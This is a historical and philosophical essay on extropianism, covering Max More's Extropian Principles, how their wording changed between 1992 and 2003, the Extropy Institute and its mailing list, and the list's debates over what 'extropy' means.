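# Extropianism: perpetual progress, boundless expansion and the place of persons

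## What was extropianism, and who were the extropians?

Extropianism is a philosophy of open-ended improvement through science and technology. The British-born philosopher Max More set it out in the Extropian Principles, a short statement that he revised repeatedly between about 1990 and 2003. Extropians hoped to stop ageing, become more intelligent, redesign their bodies and eventually live beyond Earth, and most of them also wanted much less government. They formed an early branch of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use science and technology to go beyond human biological limits. Their name comes from "extropy", More's loose counterpart to entropy, which covers intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropians as those who seek to increase extropy.

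One extropian might value progress because it is good for the persons who progress, while another might value the growth of intelligence in itself, whoever or whatever has it. This difference matters much more when they discuss a machine smarter than everyone alive than when they discuss vitamins.

### Fifty copies of a magazine

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, that More became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor while he was a student. Alcor is an American cryonics organisation that freezes people at death in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. More then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate at the University of Southern California. According to Closer to Truth's *Max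 More*, his dissertation was about what continues in a person despite great change over time. He changed his name to More as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static".

In Los Angeles he met Tom W. Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. They published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay by an AI researcher who knew several extropians. Sixteen more issues followed by 1996, and the magazine then moved to the web. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki entry, lists articles on topics including neural networks, cryonics, the case against monogamy, privately produced law and wormholes. Hal Finney wrote in the magazine about electronic cash and Nick Szabo about smart contracts, more than a decade before Bitcoin.

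Bell coined the magazine's title. According to Morrow (1996), in *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?*, Bell was rewriting physics equations in his journal on 10 January 1988, replacing grams with bits, so that density (grams per cubic metre) became "resolution" (bits per cubic metre). By the next day he had reached entropy and wanted a word for its opposite.

Bell invented the word "extropy" independently and gave it its lasting meaning, but he was not the first to use it. Cordeiro, in *The Principles of Extropy*, found it in a 1967 volume on cryogenics, a 1978 volume on cybernetics and a 1983 *Star Trek* novel by Diane Duane. Bell himself pointed to "extropic" in another 1983 novel, J. Neil Schulman's *The Rainbow Cadenza*, which he had not known about, and admitted that the derivation was obvious. More neither invented the word nor used it first, although Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*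 credited him with it. He had disclaimed credit in 1996, in *The current definition of "extropy"*, and did so again in 2013.

### The institute, the list and the conferences

Accounts disagree about when the Extropy Institute was founded. Its last president, the artist Natasha Vita-More, gave 1990 in Extropy Institute's *Next Steps*, the closing letter of 2006, and Cordeiro, a former director, gives the same year. More (1997) gave 1992 in *Extropy Institute*, a notice to the mailing list. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) and *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), both by people who knew the movement well, also give 1992.

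Documents from the time better support the later date, 1992, for the institute's start as an organisation, though 1990 may mark some informal beginning. The seventh issue of the magazine came out in 1991, and More announced the institute's launch two issues later, alongside version 2.0 of the Principles. The copy of version 2.01 on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist nonprofit, is dated 7 August 1992 and signed by More as the institute's executive director.

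The extropians' email list, which started in 1991, was already running by then. For most subscribers the list was the movement, since, as Hughes noted, most people who thought of themselves as extropians had never met another one. When a subscriber asked to read the old posts, More (1996) replied that no archive existed for the first five years. The public archive starts in July 1996, and extropians' earlier arguments survive mostly in the magazine and in other people's quotations.

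Extropy Institute held its Extro conferences in 1994, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001. (Cordeiro starts them in 1992, but the institute's *Conferences & Summits* begins with 1994.) Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the first keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the second. Eric Drexler, who had launched the idea of nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), gave the third, which drew 165 people.

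### The regulars

Eric Watt Forste, an extropian who helped write the group's FAQ, suggested some ways to recognise a member. One was "disagreeing with another self-identified 'extropian' on at least one point". The people who matter most to the arguments about progress and AI clearly had such disagreements.

Vita-More, who went by Nancie Clark until the 1990s and later married More, wrote a Transhuman Manifesto in 1983. Moravec sat on the institute's board and held the starkest view of machines replacing humanity. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed "idea futures" in the magazine. These are markets where people bet on disputed questions so that the prices show what informed bettors believe. He also worked out what might happen to an economy if computer copies of human minds arrived before other forms of advanced AI.

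Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom came from Sweden. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed to be more academic than the extropians and open to every political persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American with little formal schooling, wanted to write a "seed AI", a modest program that could repeatedly make itself smarter by rewriting its own code. In September 1999 Yudkowsky, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the list how the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had found their first funders and volunteers, adding "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know". A year later Goertzel reported that discussions on Yudkowsky's own email list had led to a Singularity Institute.

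Its name used a term from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer whose idea of a coming break in history preoccupied the list's members.

### A working vocabulary

"Transhuman" originally meant a transitional human. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, applied it to people whose technology, habits and values linked them to the next stage of evolution. The signs he listed included prostheses, plastic surgery, frequent travel and the rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom remarked that nobody ever satisfactorily explained why having a nose job and flying often bring a person closer to posthumanity. Max More wanted transhumanism to be a commitment and not just a lifestyle. In 1990 he described it as a class of philosophies "that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition".

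A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues used the word for future life-forms evolved from today's humans. Transhumanists also came to use it for minds that were never human, and this wider sense is the relevant one in arguments about AI.

Uploading, one proposed way to become posthuman, means moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer by copying its functional structure. Bostrom describes three stages. Technicians first scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices through automated microscopes. They then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and add computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they run the whole structure on a powerful computer, which may control a robot body or a simulated one. Hibbert and colleagues preferred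 a version in which tiny computers gradually replace the neurons of a living brain, with no break in consciousness and no duplicate left over.

A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting one. If people build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, it will also surpass them at designing machines. It can then design a better machine than people can, and its successor can do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The alternative is intelligence amplification, or "IA" on the mailing list, which would give the added intelligence to existing people instead of new machines, through drugs, implants or closer links to computers.

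Either could bring on the Singularity, a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. In 1993, Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The extropians were less settled about what the word meant. One definition, from Hibbert and colleagues, was the time when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. They also gave Vinge's version, a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and observed that this horizon ought to recede as people approach it.

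They did give a date, though, of about 2035. The reasoning shows how extropians liked to argue. They assumed a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing at most 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second. A 300 MHz, 64-bit chip of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. For the cost of hiring one engineer, an employer could buy roughly 100 computers, which together handled 2 × 10¹² bits per second, too few by a factor of about 50,000. Closing that gap would take 16 doublings. Computing power per dollar was doubling every two years, so that meant 32 years, or until about 2030.

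The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every synapse fires at its peak rate, and it covers only the hardware, not whether anyone would know what program to run. Many extropians expected a major breakthrough sooner. Hughes cites a poll from early 2002 in which respondents' average date for the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

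### What extropians read

More attached a reading list to the Principles, and Hibbert and colleagues recommended ten basic books of their own. Several of the books were political. Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* celebrates inventors and industrialists who withdraw from a society that lives off them. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, defended individual freedom partly because no planner can gather the knowledge that millions of people hold separately. David Friedman went further in *The Machinery of Freedom*, proposing that private firms take over even law and policing. Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* fits less neatly, because Popper was not an anarchist and wanted institutions that let people criticise their rulers and correct mistakes.

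The extropians also drew on Julian Simon, an economist who held that human ingenuity is the ultimate resource and that shortages prompt people to find substitutes. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* gave them evolutionary theory and the notion that ideas also spread by copying and compete for room in people's heads. The engineering came from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which covered molecular machines, and Moravec's *Mind Children*, which covered robots and uploaded minds.

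The idea that order can grow without anyone designing it connects the economists, biologists and roboticists here. Hibbert and colleagues applied it to politics, arguing that evolution needs both variation and selection, and that conservatives dislike the variation, modern liberals dislike the selection, and extropians appreciate both. The same idea led some extropians to "agoric computing", in which programs inside a computer bid against each other for processor time and disk space. That is a testable engineering proposal. The political analogy proves less than extropians hoped, because selection favours whatever spreads, which need not be good for anyone.

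Many extropians were libertarians, although the movement's Principles arguably did not require it. In October 1997 Bostrom told the list that extropianism includes "something like anarcho-capitalism". More objected that the Principles had never made libertarianism a defining idea, and Bostrom (1997) apologised for the mistake. Bostrom's description did roughly fit the membership, however. The first issue of *Extropy* had listed libertarian politics among its topics, and in the 2002 poll 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or chose "anarchist/self-governance". More than 80% of respondents were male, and over half were under 30.

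### Visitors from the press

The journalist Ed Regis attended the first Extro conference and wrote about it for *Wired* in 1994, which made the group far more visible. McClellan visited the group in Los Angeles the next year and found programmers, philosophy graduates and a builder of props for science fiction films packed into a suburban flat. They had a special handshake that ended with a leap to the stars, although the flat's ceiling was too low for it. A man who called himself Jay Prime Positive said that after uploading he wanted several bodies, at least one of them female.

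The *Observer* billed extropianism as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan was kinder, writing that More argued for wild ideas so calmly that a listener was drawn in, and that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. When McClellan raised the charge of elitism, More answered that the benefits of the extropian future would trickle down to everyone over the long run, which reminded McClellan of Margaret Thatcher.

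He also reported that the institute had about 360 paid-up members, that another 500 people read the list, and that its headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment. More admitted that it was barely getting by. In early 1997 More told the list, in *Extropy Institute information* (1997), that ordinary American members paid $30 a year. At that rate, 360 members would bring in less than $11,000 a year. By November the fee had risen to $95.

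### Why the institute closed

The board voted to shut the institute in the spring of 2006. Vita-More wrote to members that the mission was "essentially completed" and that the next task was to promote the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for decisions about technology. The rule presumes that people should be free to innovate, and weighs the harm of restricting an innovation against the harm of the innovation itself. A blogger at the History News Network, in *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), regretted that such an unusual libertarian organisation was "declaring 'victory'". Cordeiro, who was on the board at the time, later wrote for the Lifeboat Foundation that "little financial support" was also a factor.

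The explanations are compatible. The institute had set out to develop a philosophy and start a movement. By 2005 the movement existed, but much of it had moved outside the institute. Bostrom put the World Transhumanist Association at roughly 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. More discussed the institute's finances in a 2023 reply at The Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history of technology. He wrote that two graduate students had started the institute with no money, which he said was "not the best way to start an organization."

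## What do the Extropian Principles say about progress and limits?

The Extropian Principles are a list of ideals, five of them in the mid-1990s and seven from 1998. Max More states each one in a sentence or two and, in the fuller versions, explains it over several paragraphs. The first principle calls for endless progress and the removal of limits. The others describe how to pursue these goals, chiefly by changing oneself, using technology and keeping society free. More wrote every version, but he posted drafts to the mailing list and made many of the changes in response to members' objections.

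The table shows two principles in four versions. The 1992 wording comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's copy. Version 2.6 has two dates because one copy has a 1995 copyright notice and the copy More posted to the list in July 1996 is dated January 1996. The final wording comes from *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003).

| Version | First principle | Seeks more | Lifespan | Last words of the first principle | Principle on social order |
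|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (August 1992) | Boundless Expansion | intelligence, wisdom, personal power | unlimited | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" | Spontaneous Order |
| 2.6 (1995 or January 1996) | Boundless Expansion | intelligence, wisdom, effectiveness | unlimited | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | Spontaneous Order |
| 3.0 (1998) | Perpetual Progress | intelligence, wisdom, effectiveness | indefinite | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | Open Society |
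| 3.11 (2003) | Perpetual Progress | intelligence, wisdom, effectiveness | open-ended | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" | Open Society |

### More intelligence, longer life, fewer limits

Every version lists more intelligence and wisdom first. The "personal power" of 1992 had become "effectiveness" by version 2.5, according to *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a list member's comparison of the two versions (Walker, 2000). Perhaps More changed the term to avoid suggesting power over other people, since he also wrote in version 2.6 that extropians wish neither to rule others nor to be ruled by them.

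More thought it absurd to accept "natural" limits to life meekly. He first asked for an unlimited lifespan, then an indefinite one, then an open-ended one. The later terms are weaker, since someone with an indefinite lifespan has no fixed date of death but may still die by accident or by choice. He had already replaced "infinite existence" with "advancing without end", which describes an activity and doesn't guarantee anyone's survival. He also expected long lives to improve behaviour, because people who plan to live for centuries have more reason to look after their surroundings. He wrote in version 2.6 that longer lifespans "will foster" wisdom and foresight, but weakened this to "may foster" in version 3.0.

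The Principles next call for the removal of limits. The 1992 list named natural, social, biological and psychological limits, but by version 2.5 "political" and "cultural" had replaced "natural" and "social". More did not sort his examples under these headings, but the longer text makes his meaning fairly clear. Political limits include officials who decide which experiments people may perform on themselves. Cultural limits include the belief that human nature should stay as it is because God or nature intended it. Ageing and the present capacity of the brain are biological limits. Psychological limits include dogma and the inherited urges that push people into fear, hostility and domination.

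Up to version 3.0, this clause called for removing limits "to self-actualization and self-realization", terms from psychology for fulfilling one's potential. A law against murder is not obviously such a limit. The next clause is looser, calling for "perpetually overcoming constraints on our progress and possibilities" without saying which constraints should stay. More's longer explanation adds the phrase "no limits unquestionable", which allows people to question a limit and decide to keep it. The first principle could therefore mean that every restriction should be abolished or that every restriction must be justified. Only the second reading fits More's insistence on respecting other people.

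The prediction that life will expand into space became less certain with each revision. In version 2.6 the future "will bring a graduation from Earth". In version 3.0 extropians "expect" life to leave the planet, and by 2003 life is "likely" to do so. Space mattered to More partly because it holds energy and materials for a growing economy. For growth on Earth, he relied on Julian Simon's argument about shortages and substitutes, and concluded that growth does not need to be restrained. Whether physics allows endless growth is a separate question. In version 2.6 More also attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe". He cut this from version 3.0, where he called growth compatible with environmental quality and promised to avoid both complacency and recklessness.

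### Changing oneself

In Self-Transformation, More makes the same demand of each person, asking for continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement through critical thinking, personal responsibility and experiment. He argues that this work never ends because a probing mind can always imagine a better self, so self-esteem today must not turn into self-satisfaction. A curious person will therefore keep finding things to improve, but it doesn't follow that every improvement is worth making. To support that further claim, More relies on a preference for "challenge over comfort, innovation over emulation, transformation over torpor".

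His methods in version 2.6 included meditation, accelerated learning, fuzzy logic and General Semantics, a discipline that tries to improve thinking through attention to language. He also listed drugs that act on the brain, and expected direct links between brains and computers "soon". He suggested "biostasis", which covers cryonics, as an interim measure against death, and uploading as a long-term possibility. In his account, people first become transhuman by living according to the Principles, and become posthuman later, when technology lets them rebuild their bodies and brains.

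Version 3.0 omits biostasis and uploading from Self-Transformation, and it also omits the Singularity, which version 2.6 had mentioned as something "some of us" expected. More may still have been interested in them, since he wrote in the new introduction that the document deliberately avoided particular beliefs, technologies and conclusions. In place of some of this material, he added that self-transformation is not self-absorption and that extropians should improve others only by example, argument and voluntary means.

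### The principles about means

Dynamic Optimism, later called Practical Optimism, is a rule about how to act. Max More contrasts it with faith, by which he means confidence that God, the state or even extraterrestrials will solve our problems, which allows people to sit and wait. An optimist in More's sense expects a good result only because people will work for it, and changes strategy when the work fails. In version 2.6, he made success sound simpler by writing that it "requires only" self-belief, hard work and a willingness to revise one's plans. He removed "only" in version 3.0.

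The principle of Intelligent Technology is that people should use science to overcome the limits of their biology, culture and environment. In version 3.0 More added that extropians pursue technology as a means to a better life, not for its own sake. He also changed a forecast. In version 2.6 people end by "merging with" their intelligent technology, but in version 3.0 they end by integrating it into themselves. This small edit leaves the person as the thing that continues. In both versions More listed artificial intelligence among the technologies he expected to speed up the transformation. The 2003 list omits it but keeps "intelligent agents" and "intelligence intensifiers".

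Self-Direction and Rational Thinking were added to the list in 1998. Self-Direction means working out one's own values, choosing among one's competing desires and taking responsibility for the results, while respecting other people's right to do the same. Rational Thinking means treating all beliefs as fallible, including the Principles themselves. In More's view, emotion and intuition also had a role, as forms of unconscious information processing whose accuracy is uncertain.

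Self-Direction also qualifies the earlier principles. More wrote that Extropians decide for themselves "in what ways to change or to stay the same". A person who thinks carefully and chooses to stay as they are has followed Self-Direction but apparently neglected Self-Transformation. More supplied no ranking to settle such cases. He told the list in October 2000 that he saw the Principles as a network of connected ideas without one ultimate value, "more like attractors than axioms". An attractor is a state towards which a system tends, so the Principles can give a direction without deciding every conflict.

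### "Pave over the universe"

In August 1996, two years before version 3.0 came out, More told the list that Boundless Expansion would become "Boundless Improvement". The change broke the mnemonic BEST DO IT SO, formed from the initials of the five principles. Bell suggested replacements, including "SO LIBIDO", which was based on "limitless improvement". Forste was wary because critics elsewhere were already accusing extropians of being sex maniacs. More replied that others accused them of hating sex and anything physical.

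Forste's better objection was that the phrase "unlimited progress" would connect extropians to classical liberalism but also lead opponents to revive their old arguments against Condorcet, the Enlightenment philosopher they associated with inevitable progress. Forste wanted extropians to explain that unlimited progress could be possible without being inevitable. He and More both rejected "boundless evolution" because biologists use "evolution" without implying improvement.

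The September 1998 draft had "boundless improvement", which Dan Fabulich, an active commenter on the drafts, called a good change. A reply by another member, J. Maxwell Legg, shows that the heading was "Perpetual Improvement" by late October. Max More finally settled on "Perpetual Progress".

More explained the new name in June 2000, after Anders Sandberg mentioned a Swedish word for development that suggests unfolding in many directions at once. More (2000) replied that "expansion" had conveyed those many paths better than "progress" did, but that a number of people thought it meant extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". He also thought the word might have imperialist overtones. In October he wrote that the old name had sounded like growth for growth's sake and that the new one emphasized improvement. Fabulich agreed that "boundless expansion" suggested bigger is better, which he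 called a half-baked principle that nobody on the list endorsed.

One member, Michael Lorrey, came close to endorsing it, joking that he wanted to pilot a Vogon Constructor Ship, one of the ships that demolish Earth for a bypass in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He argued that "expansion" carried no judgement about how people should spread through the universe, so the complaint would have suited "Boundless Development" better, but he defended development too. Another member, Robert Bradbury, wanted to take the universe apart atom by atom and rebuild it, and the list regularly discussed engineering on an enormous scale. Lorrey wrote that such projects "do make us universe pavers" and that the sensible question was what to pave.

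So the critics had read the old name at least partly right. The goal stayed the same under the new name, at least in 1998. The same sentence about expanding into the universe and advancing without end appears under both headings, and Fabulich assured Walker that extropians were "still aiming for boundless expansion". The substance changed in 2003, when More replaced that sentence with wording about growth "in healthy directions". This ruled out some kinds of growth, though the summary doesn't define "healthy".

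### From pure markets to an open society

A spontaneous order is one that nobody designs, such as a language or a system of prices. In version 2.6, More found examples in evolution, ecosystems and brains, but he applied the idea mainly to politics. He wrote that the free market embodied spontaneous order, although no pure free market yet existed. He also wrote that humanity was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which independent agents share power and the economy coordinates their plans.

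More's reasoning applied Hayek's point about planners to prices and the information they carry. This is a strong argument against central planning but a much weaker one against democracy, because democracies use prices too. In the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies edition of his essay, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes pointed to a 1991 issue of *Extropy* on emergent order, in which Bell wrote about privately produced law and More about "Order Without Orderers". According to Hughes, the extropians of that period saw the state and any form of egalitarianism as possible threats to their self-transformation.

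This passage was still in force in October 1997, when More told Bostrom that the Principles had never made libertarianism a defining idea. More had a point about the label, since the text of the principle did not use it. But Bostrom had good grounds on the substance, because a document that treats democracy, like feudalism, as something to outgrow does sound like anarcho-capitalism.

More had doubted the principle before that exchange. In August 1996 he wrote that he had thought of removing it for well over a year, because most people did not understand the term and it could imply that extropians liked all spontaneous orders and their results. He planned to replace it with Self-Ownership, which he said would cover free markets and voluntary relationships along with personal responsibility, self-esteem and respect for others.

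However, the first draft of version 3.0, which appeared in September 1998, had both Self-Ownership and Spontaneous Order, and its praise of markets was stronger than before. Fabulich objected that capitalism was a great idea but not necessarily the best one. More at first resisted, replying that the pro-market statement was one of the things that distinguished extropianism from other kinds of transhumanism and that he did not want to lose it.

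Fabulich replied the same day that markets were just one technology. He argued that a person could doubt a particular kind of electronics and still be an extropian, and that the same should hold for a person who thought some moneyless system would allocate resources better. Extropy, he added, "is not simply the libertarian branch of the transhumanist movement". Two days later More argued that favouring markets was as general a commitment as favouring reason, because a market in his sense need not use money, banks or corporations. He said he would revise the Principles if central allocation ever proved better.

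A month later, on 11 October, More changed course and announced that he was dropping Spontaneous Order "and any talk of markets as fundamental". He now wanted the Principles to be compatible even with the system favoured by Legg, who hoped that a decentralised public AI could replace money. He still ruled out a "Stalinist transhumanism". Legg then noticed that the revised text still credited "the market price system" with preventing any need for a brake on growth. More offered to find more inclusive wording, and the finished version credits "an effective economic system" instead.

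The new principle, Open Society, takes its name and much of its method from Popper. It supports free speech, experiment, the rule of law and the decentralisation of power. It allows many kinds of social order but excludes theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian systems. People may even join strict, hierarchical communities, provided they are free to leave. Max More wanted to improve institutions one at a time, because changes to a complex system have unintended consequences. He replaced the idea of a perfect society with "extropia", an open framework in which individuals and voluntary groups build the institutions they prefer.

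Between versions 2.6 and 3.0, the official text moved from libertarianism towards liberalism. The earlier text named the free market as the way to organise society, while the later one protects people's freedom to criticise, experiment and leave, and allows economic arrangements to change. The move was incomplete. Under Self-Direction, version 3.0 still has More's declaration that coercion is unacceptable even for the purported "good of the whole". Read strictly, that would rule out compulsory taxation, which most liberals accept. Version 3.0 no longer lists democracy among the things to outgrow, but More did not endorse it by name. Cordeiro's later copy of the 2003 summary has the heading "Open Society — Information and Democracy", but the lines below it don't mention democracy.

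More's own politics seem to have changed less than the document. He no longer required other extropians to agree with him, but in the same exchange with Legg he wrote that he firmly believed a market price system was currently the best way to secure freedom and growing wealth, so long as governments interfered only to refine the underlying legal rules.

### Had the text gone soft?

Walker had memorised version 2.5 and had been chanting three of its principles for years. Version 3.0, which she read in October 2000, renamed two of them and dropped the third. She found the new text "politically correct" and preferred the wording about "shunning" blind faith to the wording that put optimism "in place of" it. She also thought the phrase about emotional and psychological refinement made the group sound like a brainwashing cult. Getting into space was the focus of her life, and she wrote that "PRACTICAL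 optimism is not going to get us into space".

She also complained that Spontaneous Order had grown into three dull principles, but she was partly mistaken. Much of the text under Self-Direction and Rational Thinking came from Self-Transformation, which already contained the paragraphs on coercion, responsibility and blind faith in version 2.6. The new list did drop the part of Spontaneous Order that had nothing to do with politics, and Fabulich regretted the loss. He thought self-organising systems were interesting and important in their own right, and he held that anything that works like a brain is conscious, even a crowd of people who each act as a neuron.

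The word "dynamic" had caused trouble before Walker arrived. Fabulich reported that outsiders heard "dynamic optimism" as "extreme optimism". It reminded Curt Adams of salespeople who chased one miracle fix after another without ever checking whether any worked. In September 1998, More proposed "practical" instead because it suggested optimism that was active and critical, without new-age associations. Geoff Smith had never heard the objection outside the group and suspected that members were overreacting to the occasional charge that extropy was a cult. Damien Sullivan had once tried to explain extropianism by reciting the Principles, thought he sounded like a cult member, and decided he would rather say "Enlightenment plus Darwin and Turing".

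More was annoyed by the charge of political correctness, which he said contradicted his entire life, but Walker was right about the tone. When More posted the first draft, in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he wrote that one aim was to tone the style down slightly so that it felt "more sober". The style became more sober still after Walker's complaint. When others say enough is enough, extropians reply "Forward! Upward! Outward!" in versions 2.6 and 3.0, but "let's try again with a fresh approach" in the 2003 version.

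By then More had also stopped naming the group in most of the sentences, changing "Extropians seek" to "extropy means seeking". He explained that "we" now referred to anyone who agreed, and that each reader was free to accept, modify or reject each principle separately. More conceded that this tentative approach lost some "compelling emotive power", but he thought the loss was justified because the approach was more reasonable and more open to improvement.

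## What is extropy, and was it meant to be maximized?

In 2003, More changed "Extropians seek" to "extropy means seeking", adding another meaning to a word he had already defined in at least five ways. The list of things it covers and his account of what kind of thing it is both kept changing. He never intended extropy as a physical quantity, but he defined extropians as people who seek to increase it, and some of them took that literally.

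Bell and More gave an early account of extropy in the Extropian Declaration, a mock memo to the universe that they wrote in about 1989 "in the spirit of fun". They blamed entropy for broken cars and withered flesh, and described extropy as whatever increases order, usable energy and information. Another early definition of extropy was "the process of increasing" certain things, but More changed it after somebody objected. Later definitions differ on what kind of thing extropy is, whom it belongs to and what it includes.

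| Version | Kind of thing | Whose | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (1995 or January 1996) | A measure | Unstated | Intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth |
| *Extropy* #17 (1996) | An extent | A person or a culture | Intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, personal growth |
| 3.0 (1998) | An extent | A system | Intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement |
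| Web draft (March 1999) | A metaphor | People who want to overcome human limits | The attitudes and values in the Principles |
| 3.11 (2003) | An extent, and in a note a metaphor | A living or organizational system | Intelligence, functional order, vitality, capacity and drive for improvement |

Cordeiro dated an even longer definition to 1988, but it contains "functional order" and "living or organizational system", so it is probably an expansion of the 2003 text.

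### A frozen universe

Extropy is not the opposite of entropy in either physics or information theory, although the word looks like a reversal of "entropy" and Bell reached it through those two fields.

In thermodynamics, entropy is a measurable property of a physical system. Heating a body raises its entropy, and cooling lowers it. The second law of thermodynamics is that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Entropy* gives a less technical version, in which every flow of energy loses some of it as low-level heat. Negative entropy, or "negentropy", is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. When Alcor freezes a patient, the body's entropy goes down, but the patient doesn't become livelier or more intelligent. Sandberg joked, in comments on More's 1999 draft, that people who wanted to maximize negentropy should freeze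 the universe.

Growing organisms and economies don't break the second law either. Hibbert and colleagues gave the example of biological evolution, which creates order while disorder increases more widely. An extropian civilization could hold off decay in particular places, but it would increase entropy overall, mostly by producing enormous amounts of waste heat.

Information theory has a different quantity with the same name. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, used entropy for the average uncertainty about the next symbol in a message:

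H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible symbol. Random text made from 26 letters and a space has an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character, the maximum for that alphabet. A page of only the letter A has zero entropy. Ordinary English lies in between and is the only one of the three that anyone would want to read, so extropy doesn't simply rise or fall with Shannon's entropy. A source with higher entropy also supplies more information in Shannon's sense, and information was on More's list of things to increase.

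Some extropians still wanted a definition based on entropy. Machado (1996), in *Can we develop a better definition of extropy?*, preferred one from Sandberg's website, "the collection of forces which oppose entropy", although she admitted that entropy baffles most people. A few hours later, More warned against "pseudo-precision", writing that science already had a technical term, negentropy, and that extropy was a metaphor for the kinds of things extropians value.

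### Burkhead asks for the units

More posted version 2.6 to the list on 25 July 1996. The next day Lyle Burkhead, a subscriber, quoted More's definition of extropy as a "measure" of eight things and asked what its units were and why anyone should want to increase all eight. He understood the wish for intelligence, vitality and opportunity, but objected that experience can be of any kind and that valuing diversity might mean opposing the homogenization of cultures. He took "energy" and "growth" to be economic terms, and asked whether extropians wanted more of them "no matter what" and why this was "axiomatic".

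More replied on 27 July and conceded the point about units. He wrote that some parts of extropy might be exactly measurable but that extropy as a whole was not, and that he would happily replace the word "measure". He thought the short definition was still useful because most people grasped the idea as soon as they heard it.

More then went through the disputed items. He had already cut "experience" as too vague, since he had meant only extropic kinds of experience, and saying so would have made the definition partly circular. "Energy" had meant mainly personal energy, which "vitality" covered, though he added that reaching the stars would take a lot of energy. "Growth" included personal growth, so he added the adjective. He treated diversity as a quality of societies. He didn't mind cultures mixing in one place, because people with different ideas could then criticize each other more easily.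 He would be disturbed if every culture but one disappeared, unless rational criticism had somehow destroyed the others, which he found unbelievable.

Burkhead had also asked whether the need to increase eight quantities would determine an extropian's whole philosophy, from logic to aesthetics. More said no, because extropianism was a set of attitudes and values and had never been presented as a complete philosophy.

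More dealt with the units well, but he only partly explained why these things are worth increasing. He wrote that extropianism "seeks to explain the desirability of these values", but in this reply he mostly explained what the words meant. His remarks on experience and diversity do suggest an answer. He valued experience because it leads to wisdom, and diversity at least partly because it helps people think better, so neither looks like something to increase no matter what.

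Two days later, Sandberg replied that More's wording did imply that extropy was quantifiable. He thought it was too early to quantify it, because researchers were still struggling to define complexity, and he preferred the old definition of extropy as a process. He wrote that intelligence is an ability to think and act, and that people are wrong to imagine it as a golden liquid in the brain that one can top up.

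### Whose extropy?

The measure in version 2.6 is not tied to any particular person, so someone could add up all the intelligence in a country, or in the universe, without asking who had it. At the end of that version, More wrote that posthumans would "both embody extropy and generate more", and he described evolution as a "process of expanding extropy". These phrases make a person sound like a place where extropy collects, and neither appears in version 3.0.

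The wording of late 1996 tied extropy more closely to individual people. If extropy is the extent of a person's intelligence and vitality, an increase always happens to someone and will usually be good for them. A culture's extropy is harder to interpret, because a culture can become more inventive while many of its members live worse. Machado asked what "cultural growth" meant and, in *Can we come up with a better definition of "extropy"?* (Machado, 1996), guessed that it meant "more and more of lots of things we value", but she did not elaborate.

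More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, attributed extropy to "a system" instead of the two things it had previously been attributed to. A person is a system, but so are a company, an ant colony and a computer. The definition doesn't require that anyone in the system be conscious or benefit. A company that replaced its staff with faster machines might increase its extropy while the staff lost their livelihoods.

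The 2003 definition is slightly narrower. "Living or organizational" system excludes crystals, and "functional" excludes order that has no use, but the company still qualifies. Max More added a note that extropy was only a metaphor for "all that contributes to our flourishing". Companies don't flourish in the way their employees do, so the note ties extropy to people, although the definition doesn't mention them.

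### Books sorted by colour

In March 1999 Jean-Francois Virey, who said he had loved and hated extropianism for about a decade, tested the 1998 definition by asking whether arranging his books by colour would be good by extropian standards, since it would increase the order of a system. More answered that sorting books increases extropy only if the new order is useful to their owner "in ways that improve your life".

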